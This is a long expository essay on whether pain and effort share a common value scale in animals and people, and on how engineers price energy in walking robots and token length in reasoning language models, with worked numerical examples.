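Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, deny that any universal scale of value exists. In their example, a university must choose between a stronger researcher with a student rating of 4 out of 10 for teaching and a weaker researcher with a rating of 7. The university can compare the candidates' research, and it can compare their teaching, but Walasek and Brown see no general "academic quality" that determines how much research makes up for 3 points of teaching. They argue that people compare options only on some narrower value that suits the occasion. Trade-offs make sense between features that serve the same narrower value, as when a teacher's lively manner makes up for poor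 organisation.

That account fits Cabanac's treadmill results, because chest pain and leg pain both affect physical comfort. Trade-offs between money and shocks are harder for Walasek and Brown to explain. Participants in the experiment by Talmi and colleagues accepted more shocks as the money rose, and a model that subtracted pain from money predicted their choices far better than one that ignored the pain. Walasek and Brown could reply that the instructions to maximise earnings and minimise pain gave participants a scale for comparing the two in that experiment. Walasek and Brown also exclude choices between gambles from their account, and the faces offered such choices.

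*The Case for Value as a Common Currency in Decision-Making*, a recent restatement of the neuroeconomic view, accepts that the critics have raised serious concerns and responds by distinguishing several versions of the claim. It separates a currency that guides choice from one that guides learning, and a currency for comparing options from a higher-level one. It also separates the mechanisms that cognitive scientists study from the utility functions economists use to represent preferences. *Multiple Decision-Making Systems and the Common Currency Hypothesis* argues that a single currency is unlikely to determine which of the brain's decision systems prevails, but accepts that some of those systems have an internal currency.

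A hermit crab given electric shocks flinches at the same voltage in any shell, but whether it leaves depends on the shell's quality. An engineer could build a robot the same way, with a planner that trades pain against reward at fixed rates and a withdrawal reflex that those trade-offs don't affect.

### From evolved agents to designed ones

To copy how an animal makes decisions, a designer has to know the process behind its choices, which the choices alone rarely reveal. Bees, crabs and worms all accept more harm for more reward, but the worm does this with a few neurons that add signals together, and a wasp can balance costs using a rule that doesn't represent them. The experiments show that a simple weighted sum can produce flexible behavior. They are much weaker evidence that a robot needs a separate fear system or a weight on each cost that changes with its goals.

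Some features of animals are workarounds for limits that a robot need not share. The nematode has only two pairs of neurons that draw it towards volatile odours, so one odour can interfere with the detection of another and lead the worm to make inconsistent choices. A robot with a separate sensor for each hazard has no reason to copy that. Similarly, an animal that can attend to only one thing at a time may need pain to interrupt it, but a robot that can monitor its temperature while planning a route may not.

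Natural selection favours traits that leave more descendants, even if they hurt the animal or shorten its life. A hungry worm that crosses a toxic barrier may leave more descendants, on average, than one that stays put. The owner of a delivery robot, by contrast, wants the parcels delivered and the robot intact, and can replace its parts, so there is no reason for the robot to trade damage against reward at the same rate as an animal.

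The human experiments are least informative about hard limits. Talmi and colleagues set the shock at the strongest level each person could tolerate without distress, and for ethical reasons could not go higher. Participants were also free to withdraw. People who accept such a shock for 40 pence might still refuse a serious burn for any amount of money, but no experiment of this kind could test whether they would. None of these experiments involve harm to somebody else, either. The crab in its shell and the man against the wall bear the pain and collect the reward themselves, so their choices don't show how much harm to a passer-by a robot should accept in pursuing its goal.

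## Is effort the same kind of cost as pain?

In the example of the two corridors, the robot subtracts a fixed amount for each unit of effort, just as it does for pain. People and animals tend to avoid both, so treating them alike seems natural. But pain usually warns of damage, and it is less clear what someone loses by concentrating for an hour. If the loss is energy, a fixed penalty might be appropriate, but if it is the chance to do something else with the hour, the penalty should depend on what other work is available.

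### The law of least effort

According to the law of least effort, which the psychologist Clark Hull stated in 1943, organisms learn to choose the least effortful of equally rewarding options (*Do humans prefer cognitive effort over doing nothing*). Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018) mention in *The Effort Paradox* that rats learn to avoid both the more tiring arm of a maze and options that demand more thought.

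The law applies only when the options are equally rewarding, so it fits both an agent that weighs effort against reward and one that uses effort only to break ties. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to offer a larger reward for the harder option. *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?* (Westbrook, Kester and Braver, 2013) did this by measuring how much mental effort reduced the value people placed on sums of money.

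Many such studies use the N-back task. Participants watch a series of letters and say whether each one matches the letter N places earlier, so in the 3-back version they have to keep updating a list of the last three. In a 2026 review, *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?*, Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau report that people find the task more effortful as N rises and usually prefer the easier versions. People also give up money to avoid the hardest versions, so mental effort affects their choices even when the options don't pay the same.

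### The cost of what the agent is not doing

According to an older theory, mental effort uses up glucose. Bermúdez, in *What is the feeling of effort about?*, notes that later tests did not support this theory, and that the brain uses roughly as much energy at rest as during hard thinking. Otto and colleagues estimate that about 20 per cent of the brain's energy use varies with demand, which they consider too much to ignore.

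Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013), in *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance*, proposed an explanation that does not need a fuel. Attention and working memory are limited, so using them for one task keeps them from another:

opportunity cost of a task = value of the best other use of the same resources

Suppose a robot can spend an hour tidying a storeroom, which is worth 8 to its owner and uses electricity worth 1.

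| What else the robot could do | Net value of the alternative | Full cost of tidying | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | tidy |
| Deliver a routine parcel | 5 | 6 | tidy |
| Deliver an urgent parcel | 12 | 13 | deliver |

The robot does the same work and uses the same electricity in every row, but the full cost of tidying rises from 1 to 13. No fixed cost per hour of the robot's time would be right in all three situations.

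A designer can easily count opportunity cost twice. A robot that compares tidying, worth 8 − 1 = 7, with the routine delivery, worth 5, correctly chooses to tidy. If it first subtracts the value of the lost delivery from that of tidying, it gets 7 − 5 = 2, and wrongly chooses the delivery at 5. Subtracting an opportunity cost separately is useful only when the agent judges one task without looking at the others. The cost of time in Tong and colleagues' model of movement worked this way, using an average reward per second in place of a list of everything else the person might have been doing.

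The theory has trouble explaining why the N-back task feels more effortful as it gets harder. If the best alternative is daydreaming, its value is the same during the 2-back and the 3-back, so both should feel equally effortful. According to *Feeling the force*, Kurzban and colleagues answer that a harder version leaves less room for daydreaming alongside it. If daydreaming with full attention is worth 5, a task that takes up 40 per cent of attention has an opportunity cost of 2, and one that takes up 90 per cent has an opportunity cost of 4.5. Otto and colleagues accept that this could work but worry that the definition of opportunity cost is loose enough to fit many results.

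*When do we experience effort?* (Holton and Holton, 2026) raises a different objection. Someone starts a difficult book worth 10 to them instead of watching television, which is worth 5. The book turns out to be gripping, its value rises to 15, and reading no longer feels effortful, although the television is still worth 5. Felt effort here seems to depend on the alternative's value relative to that of the current task. But someone cycling up a steep hill to a party still feels the effort if the party's value rises from 10 to 1,000 because Beyoncé has turned up. Holton and Holton conclude that "cost" has to mean something relative in the first case and something absolute in the second.

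They use this distinction to argue against theories of how effort feels, but it is also useful for a machine, because a single number for "effort" combines energy use with the value of time. The robot's motors draw the same current on a hill whatever is at the top, but the value of its time depends on what else it could do.

### How hard to try

Amitai Shenhav, Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen proposed the expected value of control in 2013. Cognitive control is the capacity to override habits and automatic responses in favour of a goal. Their theory asks how much of it to apply, as well as which task to apply it to:

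value of control u = sum of (chance of each outcome, given u × value of that outcome) − cost of u

The agent picks the kind and intensity of control with the highest value. Suppose failure is worth 0, and the chance of success is 50 per cent with no extra control, 80 per cent with moderate control and 90 per cent with intense control. The three levels cost 0, 2 and 5.

| Value of success | No extra control | Moderate control | Intense control |
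|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.4 | −2.3 |
| 10 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 40 | 20 | 30 | 31 |

The agent tries harder as the stakes rise, even though the cost of each level of control stays the same. Working harder for a better reward is therefore not evidence that the cost of effort has changed, just as accepting more pain for a better reward is not evidence that the cost of pain has changed.

Effort is also only worthwhile if it changes the outcome. If the chance of success were 50 per cent at every level of control, exerting more would add cost without benefit. *Learning when effort matters* (2020) makes the same point about people, who need to consider whether exerting control affects their rewards. But the formula is a theory of how to allocate effort that takes the cost of control as given. It would work equally well whether that cost came from energy, lost time or something else.

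### Three places the cost might come from

Otto and colleagues compare three accounts of where the cost of effort arises. According to the bottleneck account, it arises because different tasks share parts of the brain. Sharing helps people learn and generalise, but tasks that share too much interfere with each other if a person does them together. Control prevents this interference by giving one task priority, and the cost is the value of the tasks it shuts out.

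The information account charges for changing one's mind. Let q(a) be the chance of response a before the person sees the letter, and p(a) the chance afterwards. The cost is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart the two sets of chances are:

D = sum of p(a) × log₂(p(a) ÷ q(a))

Choosing between two equally likely responses takes 1 bit, and choosing among eight takes 3. If habit gives one response a 90 per cent chance, making that response takes 0.15 bits, while making a response with a 10 per cent chance takes 3.3. By this measure, the cost of breaking the habit is about 22 times that of following it. Holton and Holton describe a case that doesn't fit this measure well. Someone who has agreed to go to a bar turns left towards home out of habit, notices the mistake and turns right, without feeling any effort.

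The network account treats the brain as a system that needs energy to push it into unusual states. In the simplest version, the activity x of one region fades unless an input u keeps it up:

x(next) = a × x(now) + u

energy = sum of u² over all steps

When a is 0.9, holding the activity at 1 requires an input of 0.1, which uses 0.01 units of energy per step. When a is 0.5, it requires an input of 0.5, which uses 0.25 units, or 25 times as much. Working memories tend to lose stability over time, which would explain why holding several of them is tiring.

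To show how researchers might test the accounts, Otto and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on the 1-back and 2-back tasks. The information cost, the degree of bottlenecking and the distance between network states were all greater for the 2-back, so the simulation doesn't show which account is right. In experiments, people given the choice prefer to update the contents of their memory often rather than hold the same contents for longer. This fits the bottleneck account better than the information account, which attributes the cost to updating. The network account allows for either preference.

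The accounts differ on whether the cost of effort is constant. If the network account is right, holding a given state has the same cost until the wiring changes. On the information account, each bit could have a fixed cost, but the number of bits depends on the agent's habits. On the bottleneck account, the cost of a task varies with what the task displaces. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* suggests that the brain's control units gradually weaken with overloading and time on task. Effort would then cause something like wear, and its cost would be closer to that of pain.

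### Effort that people look for

All of these theories treat effort as a cost, as did earlier models by Inzlicht and Shenhav. Inzlicht and colleagues now argue that effort can also add value. Mountaineers value a climb partly because it is hard. People will pay more for furniture they have assembled than for the same furniture ready-made, and many species work for food even when identical food is freely available. Rats rewarded for pressing a lever hard later persist longer at an unrelated task, running down a runway.

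Some of this evidence against giving effort a negative value is weaker than it looks. Inzlicht and colleagues separate the value of effort from the value of what it produces, and the furniture example is evidence only of the second. Rats also seem to value food more after working hard for it, but one explanation is that the work puts them in a worse state, so the food seems better by contrast. That explanation assumes effort is unpleasant. Offering free food is a better test, because an animal for which work was only a cost would have no reason to refuse it. But work might also give the animal information or relieve boredom. If those count as rewards, refusing free food is compatible with a fixed cost for effort.

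*Effort Paradox Redux*, a later restatement of the paradox, offers three ways to resolve it. People may credit effort with the good feeling that comes from its results. They may be maximising reward in the ordinary way, so that there is no paradox. Or the mixture of attraction and aversion may be useful because it prevents both too little exertion and too much. Only the last explanation would give a designer a reason to build a liking for effort into a robot, but the designer could instead increase the reward for work if the robot does too little.

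Effort may also be the wrong thing to measure. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, participants rated their effort and discomfort during a memory task. Changes in the two ratings had a correlation of 0.46, leaving almost 80 per cent of the variation in one unexplained by the other. Over the task, effort ratings tended to fall while discomfort rose, and only discomfort predicted whether people were willing to repeat it.

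### When the price, the estimate or the learning shifts

*Worth the work?* studied monkeys and found that models in which the cost of effort depended on what the animal had come to expect did better than models with a fixed cost. In the better models, the monkey's expectation moves towards each effort it experiences, and effort above the expectation counts as a loss. In the simplest form, a task requiring 6 units of effort has a cost of 1 if the monkey expects 5, and 4 if it expects 2. The study did not cover changes between sessions or every other way costs could adapt, but it is the clearest evidence here against a fixed cost. Expectation-based costs are a poor model for a robot's battery, which drains just as much on a steep hill whether or not the robot expected it.

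The value of a goal sometimes changes how much effort people think it will take. In *A computational account of why more valuable goals seem to require more effortful actions*, Bioud, Tasu and Pessiglione showed people animations of treadmill routes with different speeds and slopes, each paired with a payment of 1 cent to 5 euros. Participants chose between running the route for the money and doing an easy run for no money, then estimated how much energy the route would take. They had practised making these estimates with feedback, and after every 18 choices they had to carry out one picked at random.

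The 22 participants gave higher estimates of effort when the pay was higher, although the payment had nothing to do with the route. Bioud and colleagues had expected the opposite, that attractive goals would make people underestimate the effort. The effect was small compared with that of the route, with a coefficient of 2 for the level of pay and 15 for the energy the route actually required. It reappeared with 24 new participants, even though a slot-machine animation now showed that routes and payments were paired by chance alone. The threat of losing money also raised estimates, so a good mood is an unlikely cause. Estimates did not depend on how arousing people found the background music, or on how strongly they believed that effort is rewarded in life.

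The remaining explanation is that people confuse the effort they are prepared to make with the effort the route requires. In one version, they first work out the best amount of energy to spend, E*, by maximising

chance of success at E × value of the reward − cost of E

This has the same form as the expected value of control. Their estimate then mixes E* with the real cost:

estimated cost = γ × real cost + (1 − γ) × E*

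Here γ is the weight on the real cost. If γ is 0.9 and the real cost is 10, an E* of 12 gives an estimate of 10.2 and an E* of 20 gives 11. This bias is in the opposite direction to the effect Fields proposed, in which an important goal suppresses pain, and it could lead people to give up valuable goals because they overestimate the cost. A robot's designer has good reason to keep the two calculations separate.

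Effort can also change what an agent learns from the results, as Jarvis, Stevenson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Effort Reinforces Learning*. The follow-up, *Dopamine D2-receptor blockade in humans disrupts the effect of effort on learning*, includes a model in which a quantity G sets the learning rate:

G = γ + φ × effort after a better result than expected

G = γ − φ × effort after a worse result than expected

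In this model, γ is a baseline, φ is the influence of effort, and effort is the force a person exerts as a share of their maximum. Suppose G is the learning rate, γ is 0.3, φ is 0.2 and effort is 0.5. The agent then learns at a rate of 0.4 from good surprises and 0.2 from bad ones. If an action gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, the agent's estimate of its value settles around 0.67 instead of the true average of 0.5. The agent has only become too optimistic about the reward, but an observer might think it had come to like effort.

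Jarvis, Obawede and Huynh found that effort changed learning rates in people who took a placebo, but not in people who took sulpiride, which blocks some dopamine receptors. In their simulations, this effect helped agents whose low motivation would otherwise have impaired their learning. An engineer could help such agents by raising their learning rate directly.

### Wasted effort

André (2026) proposes that effort is a neutral expense, like money, which people mind only when it achieves too little. *Do people really avoid effort?*, the opinion paper André wrote with Roy Baumeister, Guido Gendolla and Michel Audiffren, bases this proposal on a reinterpretation of earlier research, not a new experiment. Neuroscience News covered the proposal in *Humans Avoid Wasted Effort Rather Than Exertion* (2026).

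André takes two findings about children as evidence that aversion to effort is not inborn. Ten-month-old infants try harder after watching an adult persevere at a difficult task, and children of about six smile more after succeeding at something hard than at something easy. The smiles could equally come from the success, which is the first explanation in *Effort Paradox Redux*.

André also argues that adults and animals prefer the easier option only when the rewards are equal, and that the preference disappears once the benefits justify the work. Taken literally, this conflicts with the studies in which people gave up money to avoid a harder task. André could reply that the extra money was too little to justify the extra effort, so the effort would have been wasted. But judging that effort would be wasted requires deciding how much benefit a given amount of effort must bring, and that treats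 effort as a cost. *The effort hypothesis at the heart of the virtuous circle* likewise argues that people weigh the costs and benefits of effort and do not have to overcome a dislike of it.

Effort could therefore still have a fixed cost, even if it is like spending money. Shoppers can stop buying when the price is too high without finding spending unpleasant. But the proposal is a reason not to assume that effort hurts, and a robot can subtract the cost of its effort without any signal that resembles pain.

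### Heat or hard thinking

In *Forced choices reveal a trade-off between cognitive effort and physical pain*, Vogel, Savelson and colleagues (2020) made people choose between the two. They recruited 39 volunteers and excluded one for not following the instructions. Each choice was between an N-back task, from 0-back to 4-back, and heat on the forearm at one of five levels. The researchers set the temperatures for each person to produce pain ratings from 10 to 80 out of 100, and adjusted the speed of the N-back to each person's ability. Both options lasted 20 seconds, so nobody could save time by choosing pain. Every pairing came up twice, making 50 choices, and participants experienced the option they chose.

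Participants chose the heat over the mental task about 28 per cent of the time. They chose it more often as the task got harder and less often as the pain increased. Vogel and colleagues give the same figure for the most extreme pairing, the 4-back task against a pain level of 80, so some people will evidently accept strong pain to avoid 20 seconds of hard thinking.

To compare the two costs, the researchers fitted several curves to the choices. The best was

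cost of effort = k × E²

where E is the level of the mental task and k differs between people. It scored 1,171 on a measure of fit for which lower is better, compared with 1,223 for a straight line. If E is simply N, the 4-back is four times as bad as the 2-back. But the researchers had matched the mental tasks to people's performance instead of to how effortful they felt, and they acknowledge that a different scale could have produced a different curve. The result gives no support to a fixed price per level of N, but it is compatible with a fixed price on effort measured in some other way.

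Pain and effort affected decision times differently. People took longer to choose an option when it was more painful or more effortful. They also chose the mental task faster when the alternative was more painful, but they did not choose the pain faster when the mental task was harder. The same asymmetry appeared among the 11 participants who had no overall preference.

Vogel and colleagues suggest that the prospect of pain engages a primitive avoidance system as well as the system that weighs costs and benefits. This avoidance system resembles the separate fear system in Mahajan and colleagues' agent, though the reaction times offered as evidence for it in people are only indirect evidence. People can trade pain against effort, which shows that they can compare the two, but not that the brain handles them in the same way or has a common currency for everything.

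### What the feeling of effort represents

Bermúdez collects evidence that the feeling of effort, unlike muscle pain, is not a reading from sensors in the muscles. Adding lactate and other by-products of exercise to muscles causes fatigue and pain, but no feeling of effort. Cyclists whose epidural anaesthesia blocked much of the signal from their legs still felt their effort increase. In another experiment, four volunteers took a drug that paralysed their whole bodies and then tried as hard as they could to move. They could not locate the effort in any muscle, and several described it as mental.

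Bermúdez proposes that an unconscious process estimates what an action costs, including lost opportunities, and produces an impulse to stop. The feeling of effort is the experience of resisting that impulse. On this view, imagining a mountain ride can put someone off without feeling effortful because the person isn't yet doing anything they could stop.

Holton and Holton agree that effort involves resistance, but their account leaves out the estimate of cost. In their example, a friend probes for a splinter and the patient has to keep still. The pain is a signal to pull the hand away, and overriding that signal takes effort. When the splinter is out and the patient withdraws the hand, the effort ends, although the finger still hurts.

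The splinter example shows designers another way to count a cost twice. Suppose a robot assigns a cost of 4 to the heat in a corridor, and another 4 to "effort" because its planner has to suppress a withdrawal reflex of that strength. It has then counted the same heat twice. Energy and time are separate losses and belong in the total, but resistance to a pain signal that the robot has already counted does not.

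### Harm to prevent and resources to allocate

When a robot is idle, the cost it assigns to attention should be able to fall almost to zero, but the cost it assigns to damage should not. Attention can't be saved for later, so if the robot has nothing better to do, an hour of thinking uses up little besides electricity. A bearing that it spares today, however, will still be sound tomorrow. Battery charge falls between the two, because the robot can store it but can also replace it overnight.

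Pain and effort overlap somewhat. Effort that weakens whatever performs it is a kind of damage, and pain that distracts from a task uses up attention. In both cases, the designer can still ask whether the agent is losing part of its body or temporarily losing the use of something.

The weight on effort also affects how much pain the robot accepts. In the original example, the hot corridor has a pain of 4 and an effort of 2, and the cool one has an effort of 5. Suppose effort mainly means time, and the weight on pain stays at 1. On a quiet evening, when the weight on effort is 0.5, the weighted total is 2.5 for the cool corridor and 5 for the hot one, so the robot takes the cool one. On a busy afternoon, with other parcels waiting, the weight on effort is 2. The total is then 10 for the cool corridor and 4 + 2 × 2 = 8 for the hot one, so the robot takes the hot one. A robot can therefore accept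 more damage when it is busy even though the weight on pain hasn't changed, and an owner who wants to prevent this needs to limit the heat itself.

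## Pricing energy and computation in machines

Engineers who train walking robots and reasoning language models already have to weigh effort against success at the task. Effort here means the energy a robot's motors use or the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) a language model generates before it answers. Engineers usually start by subtracting a fixed penalty per unit of effort from the task reward, but the right penalty is hard to find, and they have also tried limits on effort and penalties that change.

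### What an energy penalty does to a robot

A motor's mechanical power is its torque multiplied by the speed of its joint. *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots* (2021) uses a reward of this form:

reward = forward progress − price × total power of the 12 motors + bonus for staying up

The penalty affects how a robot moves as well as how much energy it uses. Kordos, Franz and colleagues trained a four-legged robot with and without the penalty in *LoComposition* (2026). Without it, the robot bounded and had no foot on the ground about a quarter of the time. With it, the robot trotted and used 76 per cent less energy over the same distance on flat ground. The bounding robot got further on rough ground in simulation, but it failed all five attempts at the hardest real course, while the trotting robot completed four out of five. Kordos and colleagues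 suggest that bounding leaves little margin for errors in timing. When they delayed the motor commands by 20 milliseconds in simulation, the bounding robot's speed error almost tripled, while the trotting robot's rose by about a third.

A large penalty on energy use can stop a robot from doing its task. In *Learning Energy-Efficient Air-Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain*, Li, Bhimwal and colleagues (2026) trained a robot with two wheels and two propellers to climb 6-centimetre steps. They started each training run from the same policy and changed only the energy weight.

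| Energy weight | Attempts that cleared a step | Energy when it climbed one step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.6% | 740 joules |
| 4 | 39.8% | 658 joules |
| 8 | 11.8% | 505 joules |

The robot cleared about as many steps at a weight of 6 as at 4, so a designer who raised the weight gradually would have had little warning of the collapse. However, Li and colleagues trained the robot only once at each weight, so the drop might occur at a different weight in another run. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a similar pattern on a different scale. Weights of 3 to 4 cut power use by more than 30 per cent but made the robot's speed slightly less accurate, and training failed above 10.

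An energy weight that suits one speed may not suit another, so *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion* (2024) makes the energy term depend on the robot's velocity. This does not necessarily mean that the value placed on energy changes. If a robot uses 50 watts at half a metre per second and 100 watts at one metre per second, a penalty on energy used per second doubles with speed, but a penalty on energy used per metre stays the same.

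### Raising the price only while the robot walks well

A price can also be right for a trained robot but too high for a beginner. Schumacher, Geijtenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Natural and Robust Walking using Reinforcement Learning without Demonstrations*, ran into this problem with simulated human bodies that had between 18 and 90 muscles. Their reward has three parts:

reward = speed reward − effort cost − pain cost

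The speed reward is 1 at or above the target of 1.2 metres per second, and exp(−(v − 1.2)²) at any lower speed v. The main part of the effort penalty is a weight α multiplied by the cube of muscle activity.

Standing still earns a speed reward of exp(−1.44), or 0.24. Suppose a skilled walker earns 1 with an effort cost of 0.3, while a beginner lurches forward and earns 0.4 with an effort cost of 0.9. If standing takes no effort, the skilled walker's total of 0.7 is better than standing still, but the beginner's total of −0.5 is much worse. So the beginner learns to stand still, like the legged robot that faced a large penalty for every fall. In the later version of the study, *Emergence of natural and robust bipedal walking* (2025), Schumacher and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why a high effort cost early in training stopped their agents from learning.

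The method starts α at 0 and adjusts it after every episode. It compares a running average of the task return with a threshold. A second running average, S, records how consistently the first has been above the threshold.

- If performance is above the threshold and S is above 0.5, α ← α + Δα.
- If performance is above the threshold but S is below 0.5, α stays the same and Δα ← λ × Δα.
- If performance is at or below the threshold, α ← α − Δα.

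Since λ is at most 1, the penalty can rise more slowly after each setback. It rose quickly in the simpler bodies, but in the complex ones learning collapsed many times before the increases became small enough.

| Body and controller | Muscle effort | Match with human gait | Distance on uneven ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 muscles, built-in reflexes | 0.041 | 68% | 2.5 m |
| 18 muscles, learned | 0.013 | 67% | 10.4 m |
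| 22 muscles, learned | 0.015 | 73% | 5.6 m |
| 90 muscles, learned | 0.017 | 50% | 10.6 m |
| 80 muscles, learned | 0.013 | 43% | not tested |

The match is the share of the walking cycle in which the body's movement stays within one standard deviation of human data. Schumacher and colleagues also used this measure to choose the other weights in the reward, so it is not an independent test. A constant effort penalty sometimes also led to low muscle activity, but the resulting movement was less like human movement.

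The pain penalty was essential. Without it, an agent can save effort by bending its knees too far backwards, so that the joints hold the leg straight and the muscles can relax. Schumacher and colleagues penalize force against joint limits and ground forces above 1.2 times body weight. Of the versions they tested, the one without pain penalties had the least human gait. They kept the weight of the pain penalty fixed while changing that of the effort penalty, which makes sense because an agent can safely begin without an effort penalty, but not without one for damaging its knees.

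The rule sets a minimum for performance and then reduces effort as far as that minimum allows. It stops when training ends, so the results support changing the weight given to effort while an agent learns, but they don't show that a trained agent should value effort differently from one day to the next.

### Limits on energy and strain

Designers can also limit energy use directly instead of penalizing it. In *ECO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first tried fixed penalties between 0.001 and 0.1 on a small humanoid robot. Low penalties did not reduce its energy use, and high ones made the robot fall over. They then set a ceiling of 60 joules for a 24-second walk, with a multiplier that adjusted during training to enforce it. The resulting robot used less than half as much energy as one trained with a penalty. The researchers still had to choose the ceiling, which took about four hours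 of searching, and raise it to 80 joules when the robot walked twice as fast.

Kordos and colleagues use limits for strain and a price for energy. When the robot exceeds a limit on torque, joint speed or tilt, the training method reduces the reward for that step and all later steps. A 10 per cent reduction, for example, removes 5 if the remaining rewards total 50, and 50 if they total 500. The loss therefore grows in proportion to the task's rewards, whereas a fixed penalty would matter less as those rewards increased. When Kordos and colleagues used ordinary penalties instead, the robot exceeded its torque limit about 15 times as often.

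*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to the 90-muscle body. The agent earns 1 minus a bounded effort penalty at each step, and loses part of its present and future reward if it violates limits on speed, ground force, joint torque or muscle use. Its gait matched human walking as closely as the gait Schumacher and colleagues produced with an adaptive effort penalty, and it reached its best match after 21 million simulated steps instead of 90 million. An adaptive penalty is therefore not the only way to train an agent to walk economically.

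A fixed energy penalty also lets a trained robot vary its effort. Kordos and colleagues' robot lifted its feet 2.3 centimetres on flat ground and 5.7 centimetres on uneven ground under the same penalty. It could adjust because it had a map of the terrain ahead. Kordos and colleagues conclude that perception lets a robot save energy and still cross rough ground, but robots without the map did about as badly without an energy penalty as with one. Their main problem was that they could not detect obstacles in advance.

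### Charging a language model for each token

Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps, often longer than they need. *Just Enough Thinking* (Xiang, Blagden and colleagues, 2025) mentions models that generated over 10,000 tokens to answer "What is 2 + 3?" The simplest remedy is to train the model on the reward for a correct answer minus a constant times the length of its output.

Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and every thousand tokens cost 0.05.

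| Problem | Tokens | Chance of a correct answer | Cost of tokens | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 95% | 0.025 | 0.925 |
| Easy | 5,000 | 96% | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Hard | 500 | 5% | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Hard | 16,000 | 60% | 0.80 | −0.20 |

The penalty favors the short answer to both problems. On the easy problem, the short answer saves 4,500 tokens and lowers accuracy by one percentage point. On the hard problem, the model learns to guess, and its accuracy drops from 60 to 5 per cent.

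The version in *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) penalizes length only when the answer is correct. The long attempt at the hard problem then has an expected reward of 0.6 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.12, compared with about 0.05 for the guess, so the model keeps reasoning. It would switch to guessing only if the penalty were above about 0.057 per thousand tokens, compared with 0.035 if wrong answers were also penalized. However, the model has no incentive to stop early on a problem it can't solve, because wrong answers carry no length penalty.

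A moderate fixed penalty can work well. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) reports that raising the penalty cut token use on the training problems by up to half, with accuracy no lower than at the start of training. Lower penalties saved fewer tokens and improved accuracy. NVIDIA's *DLER* (2025) combines a simpler rule, a cutoff on length, with changes to the training method. It shortened answers by more than 70 per cent and was more accurate than earlier methods. The paper attributes the accuracy that other models lost to poor optimization rather than to the simplicity of their penalties.

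### When more thinking is worth the cost

The theory behind these choices is the value of computation. An agent should think further only while the expected improvement in its decision is worth more than the extra thinking costs. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CODA*, write the value of spending n tokens on a question as

value(n) = chance of a correct answer with n tokens − price × n

Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and each thousand tokens has a price of 0.05. The model should continue if the next thousand tokens would raise its chance of answering correctly from 40 to 48 per cent, because the expected gain of 0.08 exceeds the price. If the thousand after that would raise the chance only to 51 per cent, the gain would be 0.03 and the model should stop. If a correct answer were worth 4, that last gain would be 0.12 and the model should continue.

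This step-by-step rule assumes that each extra batch of tokens helps less than the one before. A model may make no visible progress on a proof for 10,000 tokens and then solve it, so a model that considers only the next batch would give up too soon. It needs to estimate the value of the whole attempt.

A fixed length penalty should make a model think longer about hard problems than easy ones, as long as extra thought keeps helping on the hard problems after it has stopped helping on the easy ones. Xiang and colleagues compared how many tokens several models used on the hardest and easiest 30 per cent of problems. A model without a length penalty used 2.4 times as many tokens on the hard problems, while one with a fixed penalty on correct answers used 4.6 times as many. Fixed penalties can therefore make effort more selective, although a common complaint is that they shorten every answer alike.

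### Budgets and prices scaled to difficulty

Xiang and colleagues' own method changes the price according to how often the model solves a question during training:

reward = 1 if correct − β × length × max(solve rate, 1/K)

Here β sets the overall size of the penalty and K is the number of attempts. With 16 attempts, the penalty per token is 16 times as large on a question the model always solves as on one it never solves. The resulting model used about half as many tokens as before without a significant drop in accuracy. It used 5.35 times as many tokens on hard problems as on easy ones, which is only slightly more selective than the fixed penalty. Xiang and colleagues made this comparison using publicly available models whose training data also differed.

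Length budgets are much less selective. The model L1 follows a token count given in the user's prompt. When it had to use exactly that count, it used the same number of tokens on easy and hard problems. When the count was a maximum, it used 1.36 times as many on hard problems as on easy ones. A model trained with ThinkPrune, which progressively tightens the token limit during training, used 2.81 times as many.

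Wu and colleagues go further than lowering the length penalty on hard questions and replace it with a bonus. They penalize length when the model solves a question in more than three quarters of its attempts, and reward it when the model succeeds in less than a quarter. Only correct answers earn the bonus, so the model can't get it just by writing more. They compared this method with three other ways of training the same small model.

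| Training | Easy school problems: accuracy, tokens | AIME 2025 competition: accuracy, tokens | Average of eight tests: accuracy, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No length penalty | 90.9%, 722 | 19.6%, 9,391 | 62.7%, 4,128 |
| Uniform penalty | 91.3%, 405 | 17.5%, 6,298 | 62.0%, 2,717 |
| Earlier penalty scaled to difficulty | 92.0%, 289 | 17.9%, 6,315 | 61.7%, 2,674 |
| Wu and colleagues | 90.5%, 168 | 20.8%, 8,650 | 63.2%, 3,276 |

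The uniform penalty did the most harm on the hard problems, as expected from the worked example. But the earlier scaled penalty did about as badly there, so scaling the penalty is not enough by itself. The differences are also small. The competition has 30 problems and the model answered each eight times, so the gap between 17.5 and 20.8 per cent is about eight answers out of 240. Wu and colleagues' model gains 1.2 percentage points over the one with the uniform penalty but uses 559 more tokens. That makes it better only if saving a thousand tokens is worth less than about 0.02 of a correct answer.

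The value of computation doesn't by itself justify a lower token penalty for hard questions. Suppose all correct answers are equally valuable, and the lower penalty leads a model to stop when another thousand tokens would add 5 percentage points of accuracy on an easy question but 2 on a hard one. Moving a thousand tokens from the hard question to the easy one would then gain 3 points without using more tokens. A designer can justify the lower penalty if correct answers to hard questions are worth more, or if the model needs long attempts to learn, as Schumacher and colleagues' walkers needed a low effort penalty at first.

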